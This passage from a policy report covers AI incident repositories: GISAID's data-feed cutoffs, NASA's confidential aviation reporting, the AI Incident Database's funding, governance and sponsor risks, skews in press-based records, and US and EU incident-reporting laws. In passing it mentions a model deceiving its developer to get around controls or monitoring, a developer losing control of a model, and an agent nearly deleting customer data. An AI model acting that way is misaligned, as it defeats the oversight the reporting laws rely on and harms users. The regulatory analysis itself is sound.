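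In *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026), GISAID defends ending this feed and three others. It accuses one user of sharing a password, another of leaving a dashboard out of date, and a third of letting people download data anonymously. All of them kept ordinary access. If the accusations are accurate, these were serious breaches of promises to depositors, and GISAID has a fair argument that it must treat famous scientists like everyone else. Its Compliance Board heard an appeal in the dashboard case and upheld the termination.

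GISAID's defense is weakest on Nextstrain. On its home page, GISAID presents the four cases as examples of "non-compliance", but it doesn't allege that anyone broke a rule in the Nextstrain case. It mentions only low demand for the package and complains that Nextstrain didn't follow up on the offer. A user can therefore lose a feed that thousands of people rely on without breaking any of the terms.

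Bedford and Neher (2026), in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds*, no longer expect the feed to return. In November 2026, GISAID was still publishing updates on bird flu and mpox and taking part in WHO negotiations on sharing virus data. Pathoplexus (2026), an open-source alternative run by scientists, added support for raw sequencing data in September. It covers 15 viruses or subtypes, but not flu or the Covid virus.

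An AI harm repository with restricted files will sometimes have to refuse access. It should publish the grounds for refusal, give its reasons in writing, and let somebody outside the organization hear appeals. Except in an urgent privacy breach, users should keep their access until the appeal is over. GISAID's arbitration clause gives users access to an outside arbitrator, but few university groups could afford international arbitration over a data feed.

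### ASRS: the regulator pays but can't see the names

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, DC, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

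The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting program in April 1975. Because the FAA also punishes pilots, a pilot who admitted a mistake might have lost their license. The FAA realized that this would stop people from trusting the program, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. In August 1975 it agreed that NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, would receive the reports. The new system opened on April 15, 1976, and the FAA still pays for it.

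FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how a report moves through the system:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes what happened. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate identification strip.
2. NASA screens the report for crimes and accidents. It forwards those to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. For everything else, staff may contact the reporter with questions. They then return the strip, stamped with the date, and keep no copy.
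4. They delete other details that could identify the people involved, and pass urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can act.

The returned strip also proves that the pilot filed a report, which matters because filing brings two protections. First, the FAA may not use the report to punish anyone. Second, if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it may still record it but will not fine the pilot or suspend the license. The second protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years, and the pilot must have sent the report within ten days of the event or of learning about it.

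The FAA states that NASA has never breached confidentiality. This is the FAA's own assessment, but pilots would probably have stopped reporting if names had leaked regularly. NASA also bars ASRS analysts and managers from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time, though many of them are retired pilots or controllers.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. In 2025 it averaged about 11,000 a month. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports, and staff had issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports.

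These numbers are a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. Monthly reports have risen more than twentyfold since the 1970s, but nobody thinks flying has become twenty times riskier. People choose whether to report, and some have more reason to than others. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 53% of the 8,846 reports in February 2026, while mechanics and controllers filed about 3% each. A pilot who has just broken an altitude limit wants the waiver, but a mechanic who spots a poorly designed part may gain nothing by reporting it. A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. Monthly reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a similar program, fell from 210 to 146 in the first half of 2025. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that safety may have improved, but also that fewer people may have taken part.

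Confidential reports are therefore good for finding hazards but poor for ranking airlines. The same would be true of AI developers, since a company that encourages staff to report problems could easily look worse than one that frightens them into silence.

### McGregor's liability argument

McGregor began the AI Incident Database expecting companies and governments to build and share their own collections. After eight years, this has mostly not happened. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames liability law. A plaintiff has to show harm to win damages, and an incident record describes harm. Plaintiffs' lawyers can demand a company's internal documents during a lawsuit, so the more honestly a company records what went wrong and why, the more useful that record is to the person suing it.

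He thinks the risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar suits were pending. He reports that many companies collect complaints, bug reports and descriptions of model flaws without calling them incidents.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. McGregor's advice to governments is to begin with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, and label the data as security data. Governments already know how to run programs like CVE, and companies resist this kind of collection less. A government could add other kinds of harm once it had the staff and experience. McGregor sees a possible route in H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 that would define the competing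 terms and start with voluntary measures.

The incentive he describes is real, but he supports his claim with experience and legal reasoning, not with a count of companies that stopped keeping records. Relabeling a record also protects a company less than it may appear to, because US courts can generally order the company to hand over a damaging bug report too, and legal privilege protects a lawyer's advice better than it protects the underlying facts.

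The more serious objection is that secrecy protects the companies that most need scrutiny. Suppose a developer knows of forty users whom its chatbot encouraged to harm themselves. Its lawyers use those cases to write a requirement that the chatbot end such conversations. The product may get safer, but the families, the regulator and every other developer don't know about the cases. Something similar happened before the TWA crash, when an airline learned from a near miss and told only its own pilots.

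Aviation responded by protecting reports within narrow limits, and those limits suggest a reasonable rule for AI. A confidential program could cover a case in which a tester stopped a coding agent just before it deleted a customer's data. It would not cover a death, deliberate concealment or a company with a recent violation. The forty cases above would fall outside it. The program should protect only the report itself, so that a victim could still use logs, emails and testimony to prove the same facts in court.

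ASRS doesn't fully solve McGregor's problem. The FAA can promise not to punish a pilot, but the companies McGregor describes are worried about private lawsuits, which a regulator can't prevent. Congress or a state legislature would have to decide how far to protect reports from use in those lawsuits. Some AI statutes already have confidentiality rules, which we discuss later.

A pilot can report to NASA without asking the airline. An AI repository could likewise accept reports directly from engineers, nurses and content moderators, which would help most where the company would rather say nothing. Their main risk is that an employer fires or sues them, so they would need legal protection against that as well as a promise of confidentiality. Hiding the company's identity would be harder than hiding the reporter's, because only a few developers have a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of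 people.

Starting with security incidents seems sensible as long as a government later adds other kinds. A company reporting a security incident can often present itself as the victim of an attacker, which makes reporting less painful. A welfare office that wrongly cuts off payments because of a faulty algorithm has no attacker to blame. Without a date for adding other incidents, a government could spend ten years building a good database that leaves out most of the people AI systems harm. Setting that date would make McGregor's plan much easier to support.

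### Leaving with a copy

People need to trust the operator of confidential files more than the operator of public records that anyone can copy. Suppose a sponsor persuades a public repository to soften twenty entries. Users who have last month's complete download can compare the two versions and publish the differences. If the license is open, they can also fork the repository from the old version, so the sponsor gains little. Bilder made a similar argument about hostile takeovers.

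Users need both a license to republish the data and a practical way to download all of it. Permission to copy is of little use if the server provides only ten records at a time. GISAID's terms show how a license can prevent users from taking the data elsewhere. When GISAID ended the dashboard developer's feed, it sent a letter asking the developer to delete all the data obtained through the feed and confirm the deletion (GISAID, 2026).

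Nextstrain's experience is close to a natural experiment because the same team had built analyses on both GISAID and the open archives. The GISAID version stopped on October 1, 2025. The open version has continued with weekly updates, and no single archive could easily have stopped it. But many countries submit mainly to GISAID, so the open version has gaps and could not replace what Nextstrain lost.

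Like the rescued US government data, a copy of a harm repository would come without the people who produce new records. Contributors would also keep sending reports to the original address until they heard about the new one and decided to trust it.

A database's reputation doesn't transfer with its files. SIB, the Swiss institute that helps run UniProt, built GISAID's first flu database. In July 2009 it cut off GISAID's users and redirected them to its own site, saying GISAID had paid 500 francs toward an initial bill of 135,000. GISAID accused SIB of planning to charge vaccine makers for access. Scientific American's *Open-Access Flu Research Web Site Is Relaunched Amid Controversy* reported that both claimed to own the project. SIB had the working database, but GISAID kept its name and its relationships with depositors. GISAID found a new host by September and later became the main repository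 for flu sequences. A repository's contracts should state from the start who owns the records, the software and the name.

Confidential files are the hardest records to move to a new operator. They shouldn't be in a public download, and a nurse who trusted one operator with her name hasn't agreed to trust its successor. Being able to switch operators therefore protects public records much better than restricted ones, which is a good reason to restrict as little as possible.

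### One incident at three levels of access

An invented case shows how a repository could combine the three designs. A hospital uses an AI scribe to summarize consultations. One summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, and the doctor prescribes penicillin. A pharmacist notices the allergy in an older record and stops the prescription. No journalist hears about it, but a nurse reports it to the repository and attaches the transcript and the summary.

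| Field | Public | Approved researchers | Confidential file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | An AI scribe omitted a drug allergy and a pharmacist stopped the prescription | The nurse's account without identifying details | The nurse's original account |
| Date | Month | Week | Day and time |
| Place | Country | Region and type of hospital | Hospital and ward |
| Product | Name and developer | The same, with version number | The same, with the hospital's settings |
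| Patient | "One adult" | Age range and the allergy | The hospital's case number, but no name |
| Evidence | "Transcript and summary" | Redacted extracts | Full documents |
| Classification | Near miss caused by an omission | Each coder's label, and where they disagreed | No further detail |
| Company's reply | Full text | Full text | Correspondence about it |
| Reporter | "Hospital employee" | "Nurse" | Name and contact details, deleted after follow-up |
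| Changes | What changed and when | The editor's reasons | Any reasons that would identify someone |

The public column would carry an open license and appear in the full download. The researcher column resembles what NASA's *ASRS Database Online* gives everyone: the reporter's own story without identifying details, plus codes added by expert analysts. A hospital with one unusual patient may be easier to recognize than a pilot on a busy route, so it seems safer to keep the story in the researcher column at first. The editor could move it to the public column if a second reader tried and failed to identify the hospital.

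Naming the product publicly is the most debatable choice in the table. Withholding the name would protect the developer from a false accusation, but hospitals choosing a scribe would learn almost nothing useful. A workable rule would require at least one piece of evidence besides the reporter's word. Here, the transcript and summary meet that requirement once an editor has checked that they look genuine. The developer would get ten days to reply before publication, as under the SaferProducts.gov model. It would see only the public fields during that time, because if the notice named the hospital, the developer could ask the hospital who had complained.

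Researchers would apply under their own names and promise not to identify people or pass the files on. They would not have to show their findings to the operator or avoid criticizing it. Employees of the scribe's developer could apply for other records but not this one. The repository would decide within, say, twenty working days, and a panel chosen by someone other than the operator and its funders would hear appeals. The repository would publish how many applications it refused and why, so that outsiders could check whether it rejected its critics more often than its supporters.

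Only two or three trained staff would open the confidential file. Funders would get the public column on the same day as everyone else. An independent institution could hold an encrypted backup of the restricted material, with written instructions on when to release it and to whom. If the operator closed a year later, a successor would receive the documents and the editors' notes, but not the nurse's name, which the operator would already have deleted.

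## How today's AI repositories are funded, governed and skewed

Running that three-level system would take a proper staff, but the AI Incident Database lists only two incident editors, one of whom also submits most of the material. The database is better documented than the other AI repositories, so it provides most of the evidence on how such projects are funded and what they give in return.

### From a spreadsheet to a nonprofit

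McGregor began work on the database in late 2018 and got early help from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, universities, charities and media organizations. The database opened to the public in November 2020 with more than 1,000 reports. According to the Partnership on AI's *Tracking When AI Systems Fail*, the database's steward was a representative of XPRIZE, a nonprofit that runs technology competitions.

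Some of the partnership's members make products that appear in the records. The board list in the partnership's 2023 annual report (Partnership on AI (2024)) includes people from Apple, Meta, Microsoft, DeepMind, Amazon, IBM, Intel and OpenAI. The database had its own organization by then, but the partnership, which AI developers help to govern, supported it in its first years. No evidence has emerged that a member ever interfered with a record.

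In March 2022 the AI Incident Database announced "a 5x expansion of funding", a new nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, and jobs at market wages (*Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff*, 2022). Four months later it had eight full-time and part-time staff, half of them engineers (Schwartz, *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting*, 2022).

Granted AI, a website that compiles US tax data, lists a $550,000 grant from the Waking Up Foundation in 2022. The grant appears twice, and it is unclear whether the foundation also paid it twice. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended another $100,000. Based on these grants alone, funder concentration is 0.74, or 0.85 if the foundation paid twice. Other donations would lower the figure, but the young organization probably depended on very few funders.

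In February 2024 the Digital Safety Research Institute took over development of the software, while the Collaborative kept charge of the data. The institute belongs to UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit that studies product and public safety. Two nearly identical announcements, the AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024) and UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*, give no sum or end date. The database's website now shows all four engineers from the 2022 staff list under the institute's name. If UL withdrew, anybody could still run the open-source code, but the Collaborative would have to find people who understand it.

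UL's involvement goes beyond engineering. One of the three voting board members founded a research center that UL's parent body funded, and Paeth and colleagues' article on editing incidents lists three of its five authors as affiliated with UL. UL is not a major developer of AI models, so it has less reason than Google or OpenAI to want a record softened. The risk is that the database might not survive without UL's support, which would be hard to replace.

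### A tax filing with one dollar in it

The Collaborative's tax data show total assets of $1 and income of $1, but this doesn't mean it has no money. According to its filing, its fiscal sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund, reports all expenses. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives donations and pays bills for a smaller project, which saves the project a lot of paperwork.

The arrangement is legal and common, but it makes the filing nearly useless to outsiders because it gives no budget, salaries or reserve. Without those figures, they can't work out how many months the database would last if a funder left. Cause IQ, another compiler of nonprofit data, lists the Collaborative as having no full-time employees. That might mean the founding staff have all left or moved to UL, or merely that the fiscal sponsor pays whoever remains.

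### Three votes and one busy editor

The AI Incident Database's board has changed in a way that matters for the risk of capture. An older copy of the database's About page lists three voting members, including Helen Toner, who also sat on the board of OpenAI. The executive director, Neama Dadkhahnikoo, was also a product manager at Google Cloud. The database records failures at both companies. A grant investigator from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, attended as an observer.

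Nobody from a large developer now has a vote in governing the AI Incident Database. Its current About page lists Patrick Hall, a business school professor who also works with AI risk consultancies; Heather Frase, who heads a firm called Veraitech and advises on testing AI; and Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University. Toner and McGregor are emeritus members with no governance position, though McGregor is still executive director. Developers have lost their obvious way to influence the database, and people who work in AI testing and risk management now hold much of the power.

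The page also invites anyone interested in joining its governance to get in touch and describe their "intended contribution". That suits a volunteer project, but sponsors also contribute, and the page has no rule barring their staff from the board.

Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, submitted 3,336 (57%) of the 5,866 reports that Mengesha and colleagues counted, and 902 of the roughly 1,460 incidents. Some fossil databases also survived for decades because of one devoted person, and were left exposed when that person stopped. Relying on one person also means less checking, because in a larger organization the person who finds a story usually wouldn't be the one who decides whether it qualifies.

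### Why the founder turned to compliance companies

In the funding appeal of January 2026, McGregor considers several sources of money, including charities, governments, advertising and paid access, and settles on the "governance, risk and compliance" industry. These companies sell software and advice that help other organizations follow rules and avoid liability. They already use the database's records, and some buy ads that appear when people search Google for its address. McGregor would like them to pay the database instead.

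The appeal came as use and hosting costs were rising. More than 400,000 active users visited in 2025, with no advertising. A dollar from each would have come close to covering the $500,000 annual budget in the earlier example, but free riding is as much of a problem here as theory predicts.

McGregor also argues that philanthropic money isn't well suited to maintaining a project, and asks readers to get in touch "if we are wrong". Both of the known grants were expressly for maintaining the database, so at least two philanthropies have been willing to pay for upkeep, though it may be difficult to get them to do it again. In May 2026 the Partnership on AI received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a group of foundations that plans to spend $500 million over five years. The announcement (Partnership on AI (2026)) describes work on jobs, authentic content and AI agents, and doesn't mention maintaining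 a database. Giving a repository $500,000 a year for all five years would take half a percent of Humanity AI's money. Foundations could easily afford upkeep, but new projects seem to attract them more.

### What sponsors get, and how it could go wrong

The sponsorship is a one-year trial for a limited number of "independent AI safety and compliance organizations". Trustible, which sells AI governance software, leads the first group. According to its announcement (Trustible, 2026), the company shows incident reports inside its product, supports the database's operations and educational work, and does joint research that both sides will publish. Its customers can also get an alert when a new incident involves a model or supplier they use.

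The one clear public safeguard is in the announcement, where Trustible promises to have no role in editorial decisions and no influence over which incidents the database logs or how the editors evaluate them. This is a good promise, but it comes from Trustible and binds no other sponsor. McGregor's appeal has no matching rule for sponsors as a group, and it offers every sponsor "direct input into the development of the database". The offer and the promise are compatible if "input" means requests for features, but neither document defines the word.

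The table sets the published terms against the eight channels of influence described earlier.

| Channel | What the published terms provide | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion rules | Trustible gives up any editorial role | Whether "direct input" covers the general rules |
| Definitions | Nothing specific | The same |
| Classification | Trustible won't influence how editors evaluate incidents | Whether joint research could lead to categories that suit its product |
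| Delay | No right for sponsors to comment or postpone | Whether customers named in a record hear about it first |
| Early access | All sponsors get it | How early, and what they may do with it |
| Appointments | Nothing specific | Whether sponsors' staff may join the board |
| Licensing | Trustible gets "authorized use" | Whether sponsors get terms that the public doesn't |
| Threat to withdraw money | The trial lasts one year | The price, and each sponsor's share of the budget |

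A developer would like the database to hold fewer and milder records, but a compliance company, which sells protection against AI failures, benefits when the list of failures is long, alarming and easy to fit into the categories in its software. If sponsors like this captured the database, it would probably include too many incidents, with extra detail on the kinds that worry corporate customers and less on others, such as people being wrongly refused welfare.

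Early access is the most troubling term because the sponsors' customers are organizations that use AI, so some of them will appear in the records. If a sponsor saw a record about a customer, such as a bank, a week before publication, it could tell the bank, whose lawyers could then write to the editors while the record could still be changed without a public trace. Nothing suggests that this has happened. But early access has too little benefit to justify the risk, since an alert service needs a guaranteed data feed much more than a head start.

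### The case for the deal

There is still a decent case for these terms. The records come mostly from published news, so seeing them early reveals little beyond the editors' judgment, whereas OpenAI's access to FrontierMath gave it the answers to a test. A company that builds a product on the records also needs them to be right, just as a seed company needs accurate gene data. Trustible's risk categories already "draw heavily" on the database. The realistic alternatives include a paywall, money from developers, or a slow decline.

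The database's downloadable copies carry a Creative Commons license, which offers more protection than any promise. Anyone can reuse the copies, even commercially, as long as they give credit and share adapted versions on the same terms. A sponsor therefore can't keep others from using the data, and anyone with an older copy could check whether records had been softened.

The same license makes sponsorship hard to sell. Trustible's competitors can build on the same incidents without paying, so the Collaborative has to offer sponsors something that non-payers can't have. This is probably why the benefits include early access and a say in development, the two that cause concern.

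It is too soon to judge the results. The January appeal promised a series of posts on funding, but by mid-August 2026 the AI Incident Database's blog index listed no second part and no post on how much the sponsors had paid. An August 9 post by McGregor, Atherton and Anastassia Kornilova, on using the records in governance work, fits the kind of research that Trustible promised in its announcement. The About page displays sponsors' and funders' logos without amounts. The trial year should end around January 2027, and renewal talks will give sponsors more leverage than they have had so far.

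### The other repositories

Much less is known about how the other repositories are funded. In the table, "unverified" means the question is open, not that the operator keeps the answer secret.

| Repository | Operator | Funder | Reuse | Conflict rules | Succession plan | Use of AI Incident Database records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | Grants, UL and sponsors, with most amounts undisclosed | Open data and code | Trustible's pledge | About page names no successor | Its own |
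| OECD monitor | OECD | Unverified for the monitor itself | No bulk download | Unverified | Unverified | Has its own news feed |
| AIAAIC | Initiative associated with Charlie Pownall | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | Once collected cases for the database |
| MIT tracker | MIT FutureTech, a research group | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | All of its records |
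| AI Vulnerability Database | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified | Unverified |
| Agent Incident Registry | Staff of Anaconda, a software company | Apparently their employer | Terms promised on publication | Conflict declared, independent corrections planned | Plans to archive a copy | Some records and summaries |

The Agent Incident Registry has the plainest conflict of interest. Kumar and colleagues state that their employer sells products for securing AI agents, and that this could affect what they collect and how they label it. They planned a way for people to get records corrected independently of the employer, but it wasn't running when they froze the data in September 2026. Their evidence rules are stricter than their governance. Every record needs a retrievable source and an exact quotation, and they excluded 52 leads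 that couldn't meet that standard. A second person reviewed all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so the review would catch careless errors more reliably than bias.

The OECD's monitor gives a reason for each entry's label and marks the reason as AI-generated. For a fraud in which somebody used AI to imitate a person's writing style, the stated reason is that the AI was pivotal to the deception and the loss of money. Other repositories could usefully copy this practice, because a stated reason gives readers something specific to dispute.

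Several of these projects rely on the same small editorial team. The MIT tracker has no records of its own. The Agent Incident Registry drew on 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, and it relies on the AI Incident Database's English summaries for some events outside the English-speaking world. The dependence ran the other way with AIAAIC, as the older About page lists Pownall among people who had gathered many incidents that the editors had not yet added.

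Researchers also depend on the database. Apart from Kumar and colleagues' paper, every study of AI incidents discussed below uses its records, and McGregor co-wrote two of those studies. A story that Atherton doesn't come across may therefore be missing from the database, the tracker, a compliance product and the academic literature.

### What the records miss

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a public repository. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the repository has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the repository's definition.

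Small disadvantages at each filter compound. If one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, about 53% of cases get in (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). If another kind has a 60% chance each time, fewer than 5% get in, so it could be ten times as common and still have fewer recorded cases. Mengesha and colleagues give a plausible example, a credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. By contrast, a chatbot that shocks an American user and goes viral passes every filter easily.

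Their comparison of the two largest repositories shows that the same records both miss some things and inflate others. Their search for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 found 12 matching records in the AI Incident Database. Six concerned individual people, three were safety tests, and three were general stories covering many cases. The OECD's 77 matches covered three individual cases. The larger collection held fewer distinct cases, although the two counts used slightly different criteria.

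Records can also represent very different amounts of harm. The software used by Mengesha and colleagues estimated that those 12 records covered between about 10,000 and 110,000 instances, nearly all from two of the general stories. From OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use, they calculated that there were actually about 4 million such conversations. Most of these probably led to no physical injury, and the estimate assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, but a repository based on press reports still could not record anywhere near that many.

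Trends can also mislead. Matching records in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers estimate that harmful conversations rose only about 1.7-fold, while conversations in which people sought this kind of help tripled. The chatbots were apparently getting safer per conversation, even though the rise in records made it look as if a crisis was worsening.

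Failures that companies catch themselves rarely appear in the database. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, analyzed 480 of its incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits had brought 456 of them (95%) to light, and internal monitoring had detected only 24. They also report that 87.5% of the internally detected cases at least partly complied with the EU's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the rest. That contrast is weaker than it looks because their software counted how an incident came to light as one of its signs of compliance, so internal detection raised the score almost by definition. They acknowledge that the database probably leaves out many problems that companies found and fixed quietly.

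The press also covers some subjects more heavily than others. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted 565 reports on 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles, or about 7.5 reports per incident, compared with about 4.4 across the whole database. A fatal robotaxi crash is easy to report on, and reporters may cover a single crash for months.

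Press coverage based on the database can influence what people later submit to it. In early 2026 the database's blog stated that deepfake fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar finding to a "study". McGregor lists the article among the database's achievements, while Abraham and colleagues, including McGregor, treat it as a warning about the care such statements need. Articles like this make the subject more familiar to readers, who may then submit more deepfake stories.

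A few prolific sources can also skew specialized collections. One independent security website supplied 75 of the 336 records in Kumar and colleagues' main analysis, and none of the 75 involved actual harm. Excluding that website raised the share of records with actual harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raised it to 40%. The skew arose because a few productive researchers had published many demonstrations, without breaking any rules.

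### Company filings are no substitute

If the repositories closed, investors and journalists might hope to find the same events in companies' official reports. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested whether companies listed on US stock exchanges report such events in their filings. They took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and special filings for the year after the incident.

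| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share of 307 |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence of it | 3 | 1.0% |
| General warnings about AI, or nothing related | 300 | 97.7% |

General warnings accompanied 278 incidents, but the warning matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of them. The few incidents that companies disclosed mostly involved large sums or formal proceedings, such as losses of about $304 million at the property website Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary.

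The study shows how little would remain on the public record if nobody outside the companies recorded incidents. It doesn't show that the companies broke the law. They have to tell investors about events that would matter to an investment decision, and one false arrest or harmful chatbot reply rarely matters to the finances of a company the size of Alphabet. The study also can't show how many incidents the database misses, because it began with the ones already in the database.

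Anyone checking whether the database treats companies alike has to leave out much of it. Of the 1,389 incidents, the records for 398 list only individuals or generic actors, such as an unknown scammer with an unknown tool. During the matching, the researchers set aside another 400 because they couldn't identify the organization with enough confidence, and 243 because the company was private.

### Telling press skew from capture

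Alphabet accounted for 86 of the 307 matched incidents, Meta for 81, Tesla for 36 and Microsoft for 35. A critic might see bias against Alphabet. Someone who remembers the executive director's old job at Google might wonder why there aren't more. The counts can't settle it, because three different things produce them:

R = N × p × a

Here *R* is the number of records about a company, *N* is the number of harmful events its systems were involved in, *p* is the share of those events that the press covered, and *a* is the share of the covered events that the repository recorded. A company can have a high *N* because its products are dangerous or because billions of people use them. Press skew is a difference in *p* between companies. Capture, if it affects individual records, causes a difference in *a*.

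An outsider can measure *a* without knowing the other two. Suppose a sponsor has ten customers that use AI heavily. An auditor collects 100 news stories about AI failures at those customers and 100 about failures at similar organizations, hides the names, and asks trained readers which stories qualify under the published editorial guide. If the database recorded 60% of the qualifying stories about the other organizations but only 40% of those about the customers, the gap is probably not due to chance, as long as most of the stories qualified. If the two rates are about equal but both groups have few records, the press is more likely the cause.

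The auditor would have to match the stories carefully. A small bank's failure might appear only in a local newspaper that Atherton never sees, which would lower the bank's rate without any interference. The website's submission queue could help distinguish stories that nobody sent in from stories that the editors left waiting. Timing also helps, because thin press coverage of a company should look much the same before and after January 2026, while a sponsor's influence couldn't have started until the sponsor arrived.

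This test wouldn't detect a rule that suits every sponsor, because such a rule would change *a* for everyone. To look for one, the auditor could compare the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor. They have different operators but probably draw on many of the same news stories, so a gap that appears in both most likely comes from the press. If the kinds of incidents that compliance companies sell protection against grew quickly in only one, the operators' choices would be worth examining. The auditor would first have to remove the monitor's duplicates, which would otherwise hide any real difference.

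Comparing the two can't reveal what the press leaves out, because both rely on press coverage. Finding those gaps requires a source that doesn't depend on journalists. Self-driving cars have one because California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report collisions. Abraham and colleagues used those reports to check how well media-based records reflect what happens on the road. Chatbots, hiring software and medical scribes have no comparable public register.

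## Government channels for AI incident reports: who holds them and who may read them

California has those collision reports because it can order companies to file them. Governments have started to place similar duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Official reports can include logs, internal investigations and near misses that journalists would never see. Whether the public ever sees them depends on who must report, who holds the reports, who may publish them, who pays, and who can change the rules.

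### The laws in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. Both laws apply to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act covers many more systems, but the table includes only its rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

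| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | The same | Developers of models with "systemic risk", generally those above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
| Who holds the file | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
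| Who may publish it | Nobody has to, apart from a yearly anonymized summary from 2027 | Nobody has to, apart from a yearly anonymized summary from 2028 | Nobody has to, and confidentiality rules apply |
| Who pays | The state | Large developers | The EU |
| Who can change the rules | Mainly the legislature | The legislature, and the office by regulation | EU legislators, with guidance from the Commission |

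The two states require a report only after a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote California's definition, which New York adopted. It has four parts:

1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
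4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The false mention of psychedelic mushrooms in an Australian patient's medical record would fall far below this threshold, as would most incidents in the AI Incident Database.

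The public can also send reports to either state. The form asks for little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies, as CounselStack shows for California. New York's office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public, so it would be free to ignore a nurse who reported a death that a developer had kept quiet about.

New York's law splits the office's costs among large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California has no such charge. Neylon described compulsory payment as one way to fund a public good. A handful of AI companies will pay for the whole office, which would be alarming if payment were voluntary. But a large developer can't operate a frontier model in New York without paying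 its share, so it can't threaten to withhold the money over a decision it dislikes. It could still lobby the legislature to shrink the office.

The office can also write new rules without new legislation. The act lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", including for information that emerges after an incident. For example, it could require developers to publish an account of what went wrong. A future superintendent of financial services could also drop such a rule without legislation.

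In both states the reports are exempt from public records laws, so a journalist can't get them by request. In California, officials can share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The yearly summaries will probably reveal little, because only a few companies train such large models. If an office received two reports in a year, it would have to leave out almost everything to keep the companies anonymous.

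EU law imposes two reporting duties. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report serious incidents to national authorities. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other cases. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the AI Office instead. A code of practice, which these developers can sign to show compliance, sets similar deadlines and adds a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach.

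The EU's definition of harm is much broader than California's. Serious harm to one person's health is enough, and so is a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A case like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could therefore qualify under the EU's definition, but neither American state would require a report of it.

### A national database without a budget

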